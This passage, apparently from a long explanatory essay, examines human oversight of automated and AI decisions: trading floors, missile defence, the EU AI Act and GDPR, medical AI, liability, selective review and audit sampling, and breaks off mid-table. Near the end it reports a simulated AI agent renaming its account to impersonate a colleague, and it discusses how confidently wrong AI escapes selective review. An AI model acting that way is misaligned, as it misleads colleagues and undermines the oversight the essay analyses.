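The floor traders, however, carried out orders rather than reviewing a machine's decisions, and people in Frankfurt still decided what to buy and sell. Liffe shows how quickly competition can remove a slow human step, but it doesn't show that traders gave up judgment they thought was valuable.

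Regulation added to the pressure in New York. Floor traders at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) once had 30 seconds to match a better price elsewhere. According to Institutional Investor's *Trading Addition by Subtraction*, a new federal rule protected only prices at which investors could trade automatically, so other exchanges could ignore floor prices. The NYSE's share of American stock trades fell from over three-quarters to one-third in four years. About 1,500 people worked on its floor in 2010, half as many as a decade earlier (Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010)).

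The remaining floor traders may have been more useful than their small numbers suggest. The NYSE closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared its stocks with similar stocks on Nasdaq, which has no floor. After the closure, the gap between buying and selling prices widened for NYSE stocks, and their pricing errors grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The NYSE also lost market share while the floor was closed and recovered some after it reopened, as SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* shows. (SIFMA is a trade association for the securities industry.)

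*Vestigial Tails?*, by contrast, found that the auctions that set closing prices worked significantly worse on the NYSE, where floor brokers took part, than on Nasdaq, but the two exchanges also differ in other ways. The 2020 closure of the NYSE floor is better evidence of the floor's effect because researchers could compare how trading on each exchange changed when the floor closed, although the pandemic may have affected the two groups of stocks differently.

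Most exchanges nevertheless operate without a trading floor. In 2023 the NYSE was the only one of 13 registered American exchanges that still had floor traders. SIFMA's *NYSE Goes All Electronic* estimated in 2020 that people directly handled only 1 or 2 percent of stock trading. If floor traders do make prices slightly more accurate, the exchange that employs them pays for it, while investors everywhere benefit.

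After crashes, regulators put limits on automated trading instead of bringing back human approval for each trade. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks, and later replaced them with limits that block trades too far from a stock's recent price. They also required brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. An older rule, which dates from the crash of 1987, stops all trading if the whole market falls far enough. People set these limits in advance, and a pause gives them time to find out what went wrong.

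Nobody has shown as clearly that competition led companies to remove human reviewers of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor introduced automated reviewers within three months of each other, but they may have been copying one another, or the technology may have become good enough for all of them. The software company that set out to double its output may have feared its rivals, but He and colleagues did not test this. A better study would compare similar firms that face different amounts of competition and record how much human review each one keeps.

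### Weapons that must react within seconds

A ship that reacts too slowly to a missile may sink, which is worse than the loss of customers that a slow exchange faces. A missile detected 14 kilometres away and flying at 700 metres per second will reach the ship in 20 seconds. If the ship's defences need 12 seconds to stop it, the crew has 8 seconds to understand the warning and approve the shot. A crew that takes 15 seconds will approve the shot too late to stop the missile, which has the same effect as vetoing it.

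Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the Brookings Institution in 2024 that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it shouldn't intercept incoming missiles. He was unsure about cases in between. For example, if an aircraft seems to be on its way to bomb South Korea and there is no time to ask a person, he didn't know how sure the AI would have to be before it fired.

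Commanders can set a threshold for firing in advance by weighing false alarms against misses, as a radiologist does. If shooting down an innocent aircraft would kill 200 people and letting a hostile one through would kill 20, the odds that the aircraft is hostile must be above 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent, to justify firing. But commanders can't choose the threshold well unless the system's probabilities are accurate, and real attacks are too rare and varied to test that accuracy thoroughly.

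During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had mistaken both aircraft for missiles, and the crews did not correct it. The deaths show that time pressure can prevent people from using a veto well. They are not evidence that human approval would have been enough, because the crews were still part of the process.

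Missile defence removes human approval because missiles are fast, and a missile's speed doesn't depend on whether a person approved its launch. Rivalry between militaries would matter more if each side automated its decisions to act before the other could. A force that waited for human approval might then lose to one that didn't, much as Liffe lost to Frankfurt. This fear is plausible, but Altman's example is not evidence that it has happened. Evidence would have to come from a military that wanted to keep human approval but gave it up after an opponent became faster, and militaries usually keep such decisions secret.

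## What keeps human reviewers in place: law, liability and payment

US federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so a hospital may not let software read them alone, however accurate the software is. This protects the physician's place from competition, but it is hard to tell a physician who studied the scan from one who glanced at it, agreed with the software and signed the report. Like this law, liability and payment are better at keeping a person in place than at making that person check the software's work.

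### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

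Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Under this article alone, an employer could let software reject applicants automatically while someone monitors it and can step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

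A second checker helps most when the two checkers make different mistakes. If each independently rejects half of the false matches and 3 percent of the true ones, requiring both to approve a match rejects 75 percent of the false matches and about 6 percent of the true ones. That is worthwhile if a false match could send an innocent person to jail. But two people who compare the same pair of similar faces will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller.

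Article 14 also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI. It doesn't mention the opposite error, automation neglect, which the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made by giving the AI too little weight. Warning such people only about over-reliance might lead them to override correct outputs even more often. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the law's focus on suppliers neglects causes such as the work setting. A regulator can check that the manual contains a warning, but the warning won't stop an overseer with 30 seconds per case from relying on the AI.

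As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it days before the deadline. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed it mainly because the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready.

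Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier therefore has a reason to sell a system before the deadline and avoid redesigning it afterwards. The same regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support this.

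### The GDPR and decisions made "solely" by machine

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has restricted automated decisions since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. The article applies to both companies and public bodies. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

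Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a company cannot escape Article 22, which covers "solely" automated decisions, by paying someone to give every output token approval. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have taken a similar view. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing the accounts of drivers flagged by its software for suspected fraud. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

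Article 22 therefore distinguishes real review from nominal review better than Article 14 does, but only if someone brings a case. The person affected has to suspect that no one really reviewed the decision and then find evidence. Uber drivers, for example, used their right to see the data the company held on them. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), proposed changes to the GDPR would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

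The European Commission proposed those changes in November 2025. They would also let a company rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026. Negotiations are still to come, so the original Article 22 remains in force for now. Britain has already relaxed its own version with a 2025 law that allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided that people can contest them and have a human intervene afterwards.

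### Autonomous medical systems that regulators have allowed

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, but it gives other companies a financial reason to keep a clinician between the AI and the patient. However, it depends on what the software lets the clinician review, so a clinician may still accept every recommendation without reading it.

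The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved most imaging AI as an aid to a clinician who makes the final decision. Regulators have nevertheless allowed a few systems to work alone:

| System | Authorised | What it may do without a clinician | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | United States, April 2018 | Screen adults with diabetes for eye damage | Eye specialists examine patients who test positive |
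| ChestLink | European Union, 2022 | Report chest X-rays that show nothing abnormal | Radiologists read all the others |
| DERM | European Union, 2025 | Identify harmless skin lesions | Dermatologists assess suspicious lesions |
| Doctronic | Utah, January 2026 | Renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs | Physicians write new prescriptions and review the first renewals in each class of drug |

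These permissions are narrow. The FDA allowed IDx-DR only for adults aged 22 or over with no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. In its trial of 900 patients, the system correctly identified about 87 percent of those with more than mild damage and about 90 percent of the rest. Doctronic works under a state programme that waives certain rules for experiments, and it may not renew prescriptions for drugs prone to abuse.

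ChestLink shows how little work a cautious AI system may take over from radiologists. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on chest X-rays of 1,529 Danish patients. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a much larger share than the radiologists' original reports had. But it classified only 120 of the 429 normal ones with enough confidence to clear them, so radiologists would still have had to read about 92 percent of all the X-rays.

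Regulators can therefore drop, task by task, the assumption that a clinician supervises the AI. The approvals weaken the argument that medicine always needs a clinician's sign-off. They don't establish that these systems do better alone than with a reviewer, because regulators assess whether a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose.

### Malpractice and fees

Courts judge a doctor accused of malpractice by what a competent doctor would have done. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that doctors are therefore safest if they follow standard care and use AI to confirm it. A doctor who rejects unusual but correct advice from an AI runs little legal risk, while one who accepts unusual advice that turns out to be wrong may lose a lawsuit. This gives doctors a reason to keep using their veto over AI advice, but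 it may well lead them to reject correct advice more often.

Fear of lawsuits can also push doctors to agree with the AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it. A radiologist who fears that blame has a reason to report whatever the AI flags. If following an AI becomes standard care, approving everything it proposes may be a doctor's best protection against lawsuits.

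Hospitals can also be sued, but they pay for only a small part of the harm that patients suffer. Localio and colleagues (1991) studied New York hospital records from 1984 and found that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. Suppose a reviewer costs $10 per case and prevents $80 of harm. If the hospital pays for 2 percent of that harm, the reviewer saves it only $1.60 per case, and a hospital that counts only its own costs will let the reviewer go.

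When an AI works without a human reviewer, someone else has to accept liability for its errors. The company behind IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for the system, and the American Medical Association has said since 2019 that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures. Liability gives the maker a reason to prevent errors and its insurer a reason to ask how often they happen. It also gives a company that can't find affordable insurance a reason to keep a physician in charge.

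Payment can do more than liability to keep human reviewers in place because it affects every case. American insurers pay a physician a fee for interpreting a scan. A hospital that lets software report alone saves the radiologist's wages but loses that fee, so its rivals gain little by copying it.

The same fee does little to improve the quality of the review. A radiologist who earns $10 per reading makes $120 an hour by spending five minutes on each, but $600 an hour by approving the AI's report after one minute. Insurers can also remove this financial reason to keep reviewers by paying for AI that works alone, as they have begun to do for eye screening. American doctors have had a billing code for such screening since 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, accepts it.

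### Operators who take the blame

Malpractice law is based on the assumption that the person held responsible could have prevented the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes accidents in which a human operator had little control but took the blame, which protected the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

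One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators for misreading the state of the reactor. But a valve was stuck open and cooling water was escaping, while a light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits this account, because the safety driver might well have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had given one person the tedious job of monitoring a car that rarely needed help, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

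Blaming the operator also makes a dangerous system cheaper for the company that runs it. A hospital that expects courts to blame its radiologists for missed cancers has less reason to give them enough time per scan. Liability is more likely to preserve real checking if it falls on whoever sets the workload. If the hospital is liable, it can reduce what it pays in damages by giving reviewers more time or buying better software.

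### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 policies. He argues that most people cannot do what the policies ask of them, so the policies do harm by reassuring the public. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, which shifts attention from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all to whether the official used it properly.

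A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision supports Green's concern. The court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept the formula secret, partly because judges were free to disregard the score. That freedom gives a defendant little protection if judges can't tell when the score is wrong.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad, as the child-maltreatment screeners showed. The claim about legitimacy is hard to test, because an agency without an oversight mandate might use the same algorithm with no reviewer. Michigan used MIDAS that way. But the proposed remedy doesn't depend on either claim. Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm, and to produce evidence that its overseers can do their job, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. An agency whose reviewers perform well would lose little by testing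 them.

### What a mandate can still achieve

A mandate can free firms from the prisoners' dilemma, because if every firm must pay for review, none loses business to a rival that dropped it. This works only if the mandate requires reviewers to check cases as well as be present. Suppose a careful review costs $10 and a quick signature costs 50 cents. If inspectors can't tell them apart, a firm that collects signatures saves $9.50 per case over an honest rival. Competition then pushes firms to replace careful reviews with quick signatures, even though they all still employ reviewers.

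A mandate also allows time to learn how an AI fails. A hospital group that reads 1,000 scans a day would need ten months to collect the 300,000 cases without a disaster that can rule out a disaster rate of one in 100,000. Keeping reviewers in place for those months might be worth the expense, as protection against a new system's failures. But this supports only a mandate that ends or changes once the evidence is in, and only if someone collects it.

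A named reviewer also gives the affected person someone to appeal to. A driver who has lost an Uber account can explain to a person that the software mistook a detour for fraud. For the appeal to work, the reviewer needs the power to restore the account and enough information to judge the explanation. The reviewer doesn't need to have approved the original decision, so a right of appeal could remain even if routine review ended.

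### Whether required reviewers change outcomes

Reviewers with real authority can change outcomes a great deal. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override this default if they gave a reason. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges released only slightly more defendants than before, and that even this increase faded as they returned to their old habits. Their overrides had largely cancelled the policy's effect, which was good only if their exceptions were better than the score. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied elsewhere did worse than an algorithm.

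Poland's employment advisors, by comparison, altered fewer than one in 100 of the algorithm's classifications of job seekers. They had too many cases, and some of their managers discouraged changes, though a good algorithm would also have a low override rate. Many Kentucky judges are elected and answer to no office manager. The contrast suggests that independence and time matter more than a formal right to override.

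Several American states, including Maryland and Texas, have added human review and other safeguards to their rules for government AI. Spatola (2026), a psychologist, warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that such rules may keep a person involved without ensuring that the person exercises judgment. In Spatola's own research, people relied more and more on AI that gave them direct answers, and later missed even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after months of using a system.

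None of this evidence compares the same system with and without a legally required reviewer. The closest comparison comes from Michigan, where fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong less than half as often as automated ones. But the agency did not assign cases to human review at random, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves.

### Rules between countries

A national mandate cannot bind foreign rivals, which matters most for weapons. On 21 November 2026, the countries in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts will write the text in 2027 and 2028. Countries will decide only after that whether it will be legally binding.

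The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia were able to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

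Even a binding rule requiring a person to approve each attack would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. An army that can't check whether its enemy is complying has a reason to prepare for a faster war, fought without waiting for approval. Inspectors could more easily verify a ban on a type of weapon they can recognise from the outside.

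Nine days after the Geneva decision, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails that Britain hopes to include in a "Manchester Compact" while it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the first, AI must do what people want, and people must be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public.

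The proposal is not yet an agreement or a law. Burnham mainly worries about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. A developer could follow the first guardrail without having anyone approve individual outputs. A hospital could also comply while letting software read every X-ray on its own, as long as people watched for failures and could switch the software off.

### When the mandate itself does harm

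If Emanuel and his co-authors are right that physicians will soon worsen the decisions of AI that is better than they are, a law that requires physicians to review those decisions will harm patients. When the AI errs in 2 percent of cases, the reviewer in the break-even example adds about 19 errors per 1,000 cases. Requiring that review for a million X-rays, at $10 per review, would cost $10 million and cause about 19,400 more wrong readings.

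Patients suffer the errors, and they or their insurers pay the fees. The hospital and the radiologist have little reason to oppose the mandate, since the hospital has obeyed the law and the radiologist has earned an income. The officials who could end it also have little reason to do so, because if the AI then misses a cancer, newspapers can name the patient, but nobody can identify the patients whom an unnecessary reviewer harmed.

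A regulator could find out whether a reviewer raises or lowers accuracy by requiring hospitals to record the AI's answer before anyone reviews it, along with every change the reviewer makes. Independent experts could then judge a random sample of the changes without knowing which answer came from the AI. If only a quarter of the changes are right, a sample of about 30 will usually be enough to show that most are wrong, which means the reviewer lowers accuracy. If 45 percent are right, the experts would need to judge about 800. The regulator should also weigh each change by its harm.

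This test can't assess reviewers who almost never change anything, because they may be careful people with an excellent AI or people who have stopped looking. Planted errors would distinguish the two. A regulator could also suspend the mandate at a few hospitals and randomly assign cases to the AI alone or to the AI with a reviewer. If review raised the error rate from 2 to 3.9 percent, about 1,200 cases in each group would probably be enough to detect the increase.

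A trial of that size would almost certainly not include a disaster that happens once in 100,000 cases. A regulator might keep the reviewers to catch such disasters, even if that means accepting some ordinary errors. In that case, the planted errors should include simulated disasters. If reviewers approve those too, patients are exposed to the ordinary errors without being protected from the disasters.

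## Reviewing fewer cases: selective review and audit samples

A reviewer who makes an accurate AI's answers worse on average can still improve them in the cases the AI finds hard. Under selective review, people check only the cases that the AI is unsure about or that could do the most harm, and the AI decides the rest alone. An organisation can also check a random set of past decisions, called an audit sample, to estimate how many decisions are wrong.

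### Choosing cases by confidence or stakes

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases. It is confident about 8,000 and is wrong on 0.5 percent of those. It is uncertain about the other 2,000 and is wrong on 12 percent of those. The reviewer from the break-even example catches half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct outputs.

| | Errors in confident cases | Errors in uncertain cases | Total error rate |
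|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 40 | 240 | 2.8% |
| Review of every case | 259 | 173 | 4.3% |
| Review of uncertain cases only | 40 | 173 | 2.1% |

This reviewer reduces errors only where the AI errs in more than about 5.7 percent of cases. The AI's error rate is well above that in the uncertain cases and far below it in the confident ones, so selective review gives the best result and takes a fifth as long as full review. The reviewer also sees an error in about one case in 8 instead of one in 36, which makes errors easier to notice and careful checking more worthwhile.

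This whole gain depends on the AI's confidence separating hard cases from easy ones. If the AI erred in 2.8 percent of both groups, reviewing 2,000 cases would correct 28 errors and add 58 new ones, and the total error rate would rise to 3.1 percent.

High stakes can justify a review even when the AI is confident. Suppose a review costs $10 and a wrong override costs $100. Reviewing a case the AI is unsure about then pays if an uncorrected error would cost more than about $210. When the AI is confident, a review pays if the error would cost more than about $5,200. A bank might let the AI decide small payments even when the AI is unsure, but have a person check every very large transfer.

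### An experiment with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested selective review with people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o without web access, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

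In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone. But when the AI put the probability at 50 percent, so that its answer was no better than chance, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it put the probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have been right more often if they had always followed it.

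The researchers used these results to work out which statements the AI should decide alone. They then tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people who don't see it | 74.7% |
| AI always (for comparison) | 73.3% |
| People always, seeing one of three rough probability levels | 72.5% |
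| People always, seeing the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People always, without the AI | 68.9% |

Selective review beat both the AI alone and people who made every decision with its help. Showing people the AI's probability in the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. A probability near 50 percent contains little information, so people had little to gain from seeing it. Even a formula that combined each person's judgment with the AI's reached only 75.3 percent. A firm with a similar task could therefore get almost all of the benefit by dividing the cases between people and the AI, without finding a good way for them to work on the same case.

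The participants' main mistake was trusting their own judgment too much, whereas the radiologists in the X-ray experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight. The researchers suggest that amateurs overrate their own abilities while professionals distrust outside advice. Selective review limits the damage from both mistakes because the AI decides the cases in which people would most often be wrong to overrule it.

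The advantage over the AI alone was only 1.6 points. The experiment also counted all errors equally, so it can't show whether the confident cases included a few errors that would have done serious harm.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold doesn't account for who will receive the case. In "learning to defer", developers train a system to predict whether the AI or a particular expert is more likely to be right. Suppose the AI has an 85 percent chance of reading a scan correctly and a chest specialist has a 95 percent chance. The system should pass the scan to the specialist if the cost of the specialist's time is low enough. If the AI has only a 60 percent chance but the specialist's is 55 percent, the AI should keep the scan.

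*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces this approach to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a training method that comes close to the best division of cases if it has enough data.

The data must include experts' decisions on many cases with known answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and does not cover experts whose behaviour changes. Experts' behaviour may well change once they see only hard cases, since they will get less practice on ordinary ones.

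*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that avoids this special training. For each case, the system lists enough plausible answers to include the right one in, say, 95 percent of cases. If the list has only one entry, the system accepts the AI's answer. Otherwise it uses records of the experts' past mistakes to choose one suited to the case.

All of these methods can fail when the AI is confidently wrong, because the case never reaches a person. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on legal cases and had them rate their confidence out of 10. ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7 percent of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0 percent, and Meta AI in 31.7 percent. A law firm that reviewed only the answers rated below 9 would have missed all of these errors.

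In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), models predicted whether they would refuse a request, and GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80 percent of its wrong predictions. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and newer ones may predict their refusals more accurately.

A separate check on the AI's answers can help, but it may miss many errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports on an AI that classified notes about orthopaedic patients and was wrong in 28.5 percent of cases. A verification step set aside 27.7 percent of the cases for review, and about six in ten of those were wrong. But it accepted about 564 of the roughly 1,425 wrong outputs, so about 40 percent of the errors would not have reached a reviewer.

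*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) found that a single threshold sends requests to human reviewers more often in some languages, whose speakers may therefore wait longer for an answer. Developers could lower the threshold for those languages, but they would first have to measure how many more errors that would let through.

### Equal accuracy, unequal need for review

Two AI systems that are equally accurate can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, and the other half to test whether the AI and its reviewers together would be right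 at least 76 percent of the time, with 95 percent statistical confidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases sent to reviewers | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the unreviewed answers | 78% | 84% |

The difference arose because Sonnet 5's confidence ratings separated its right answers from its wrong ones better. Across the 16 systems, the quality of the confidence ratings barely correlated with accuracy. A hospital that replaces its AI with a more accurate one may therefore need to review more cases than before. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and none gave a usable threshold, so every case had to go to a reviewer.

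Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 percent of these cases right, but did not measure this. The figure may be optimistic for cases that the AI finds hard. If reviewers are right only 80 percent of the time, the share of cases sent to them rises to 68.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 41.6 percent for Sonnet 5. With perfect reviewers, the shares fall to 27.2 and 25.6 percent, almost the same for both systems.

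The reviewers' accuracy also limits what selective review can achieve. If they are right 90 percent of the time, overall accuracy can exceed 90 percent only if the AI is right more than 90 percent of the time on the cases they don't review.

### Errors that leave no trace in the file

An AI can miss an error because the evidence isn't in the material it receives. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the American programme that helps low-income households buy food. In the simulation, caseworkers make the original decisions, and the AI flags possible mistakes for an experienced colleague to check before the state pays.

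From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits themselves if overpayments and underpayments together reach 6 percent of the total. The simulation covered 48 states and the District of Columbia, and 27 of these 49 jurisdictions started at or above that threshold. It compared three ways to choose what to check:

| What people check | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Only the possible errors that the AI flags | 19 of 27 |
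| Cases in order of risk, as estimated by a statistical model | 25 of 27 |
| The AI's flags first, then unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 of 27 |

The AI could detect a wage that a caseworker had entered incorrectly, because the pay stub was in the file, but not a job that the applicant had never mentioned. In the simulation, ordinary review of unflagged cases finds some of these hidden errors and some visible ones that the AI missed, which brings seven more jurisdictions below the threshold.

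Ordinary review takes far more time per corrected error than checking flags does. Under the simulation's assumptions, checking a flag takes 5 minutes, 80 percent of flags are real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80 percent of those, so each correction takes about 8 minutes. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and corrects an error half of the time if there is one. If one in ten of these parts contains an error, each correction takes 200 minutes. Where both approaches reached the target, risk-based review alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

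Nobody has shown that an AI can find errors in real SNAP files this reliably. The assumption about ordinary review is also uncertain, since a colleague who spends ten minutes on the same file may not find an undisclosed job either. The result depends heavily on what information the AI has. When the simulation let the AI detect unreported income as well, the AI's flags alone were enough in all 27 jurisdictions. Giving the AI access to payroll records might therefore replace some of the ordinary review.

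### How audit samples work

SNAP already has a large audit sample. Each month, every state draws a random set of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine each household's file, interview the household again and collect new information. Reviewing every household this way would be far too slow, but a sample is enough to estimate a state's error rate.

If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent. This is the 3/n rule, and it works because if the rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

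That conclusion holds only if the auditors notice every error in the sample. If they notice a share s of the errors, the number of clean cases needed to show that the error rate is below p is about

n = 3 / (p × s).

Auditors who notice only half of the errors need about 6,000 clean cases. An organisation can estimate the share of errors its auditors notice by planting some errors in the sample.

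Auditors can be more suspicious than reviewers, because a false alarm in an audit doesn't change the decision. If auditors wrongly question 3 percent of 3,000 correct decisions, a colleague has to recheck 90 cases. A reviewer who made the same mistakes before the decisions took effect would cause 90 errors.

The required sample is about the same size for any large number of decisions. At $10 each, 3,000 audits cost $30,000. That is 30 cents per decision for a firm that makes 100,000 decisions, but 0.3 cents for one that makes ten million.

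An audit can also reveal confident errors that selective review misses. In the example with 10,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 0.5 percent of its confident cases, so a random sample of 600 confident cases would contain about three errors. If auditors found 12, the error rate would probably be about 2 percent, and the firm would need a stricter threshold or a better AI.

### Rare catastrophes and irreversible acts

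Random samples are good at revealing common faults. A fault that affects 1 percent of decisions will appear about 30 times in a sample of 3,000. But if an AI makes a million decisions a year and one is catastrophic, the same sample has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Auditors would have to check 950,000 decisions to have a 95 percent chance of including it.

Sampling dangerous decisions more heavily helps somewhat. If only 10,000 of the million decisions could cause a catastrophe, auditing 3,000 of those would give a 30 percent chance of including the catastrophic one. Small tests provide even weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Chatrath and colleagues had 375 cases in their final test, so an estimate of the worst 1 percent of outcomes would be based on about four cases. They recommend reporting "insufficient evidence" when a sample is too small, rather than accepting a higher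 risk.

An audit also comes after the decision has taken effect. A state that underpaid a household can make up the difference, but a company can't recover a deleted database without a backup. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated company in which an AI agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. The agent renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name.

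Wang and colleagues used an AI to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Returning the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again, which was a more common obstacle than irreversible effects. A company that relies on undoing mistakes therefore needs to correct their cause as well as their effects. If an action can't be undone at all, someone or something has to check it beforehand, however confident the AI is.

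### Whether the reviewed share shrinks to nothing

Selective review becomes cheaper as AI improves, but each review also tends to achieve less. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o and could search the web:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
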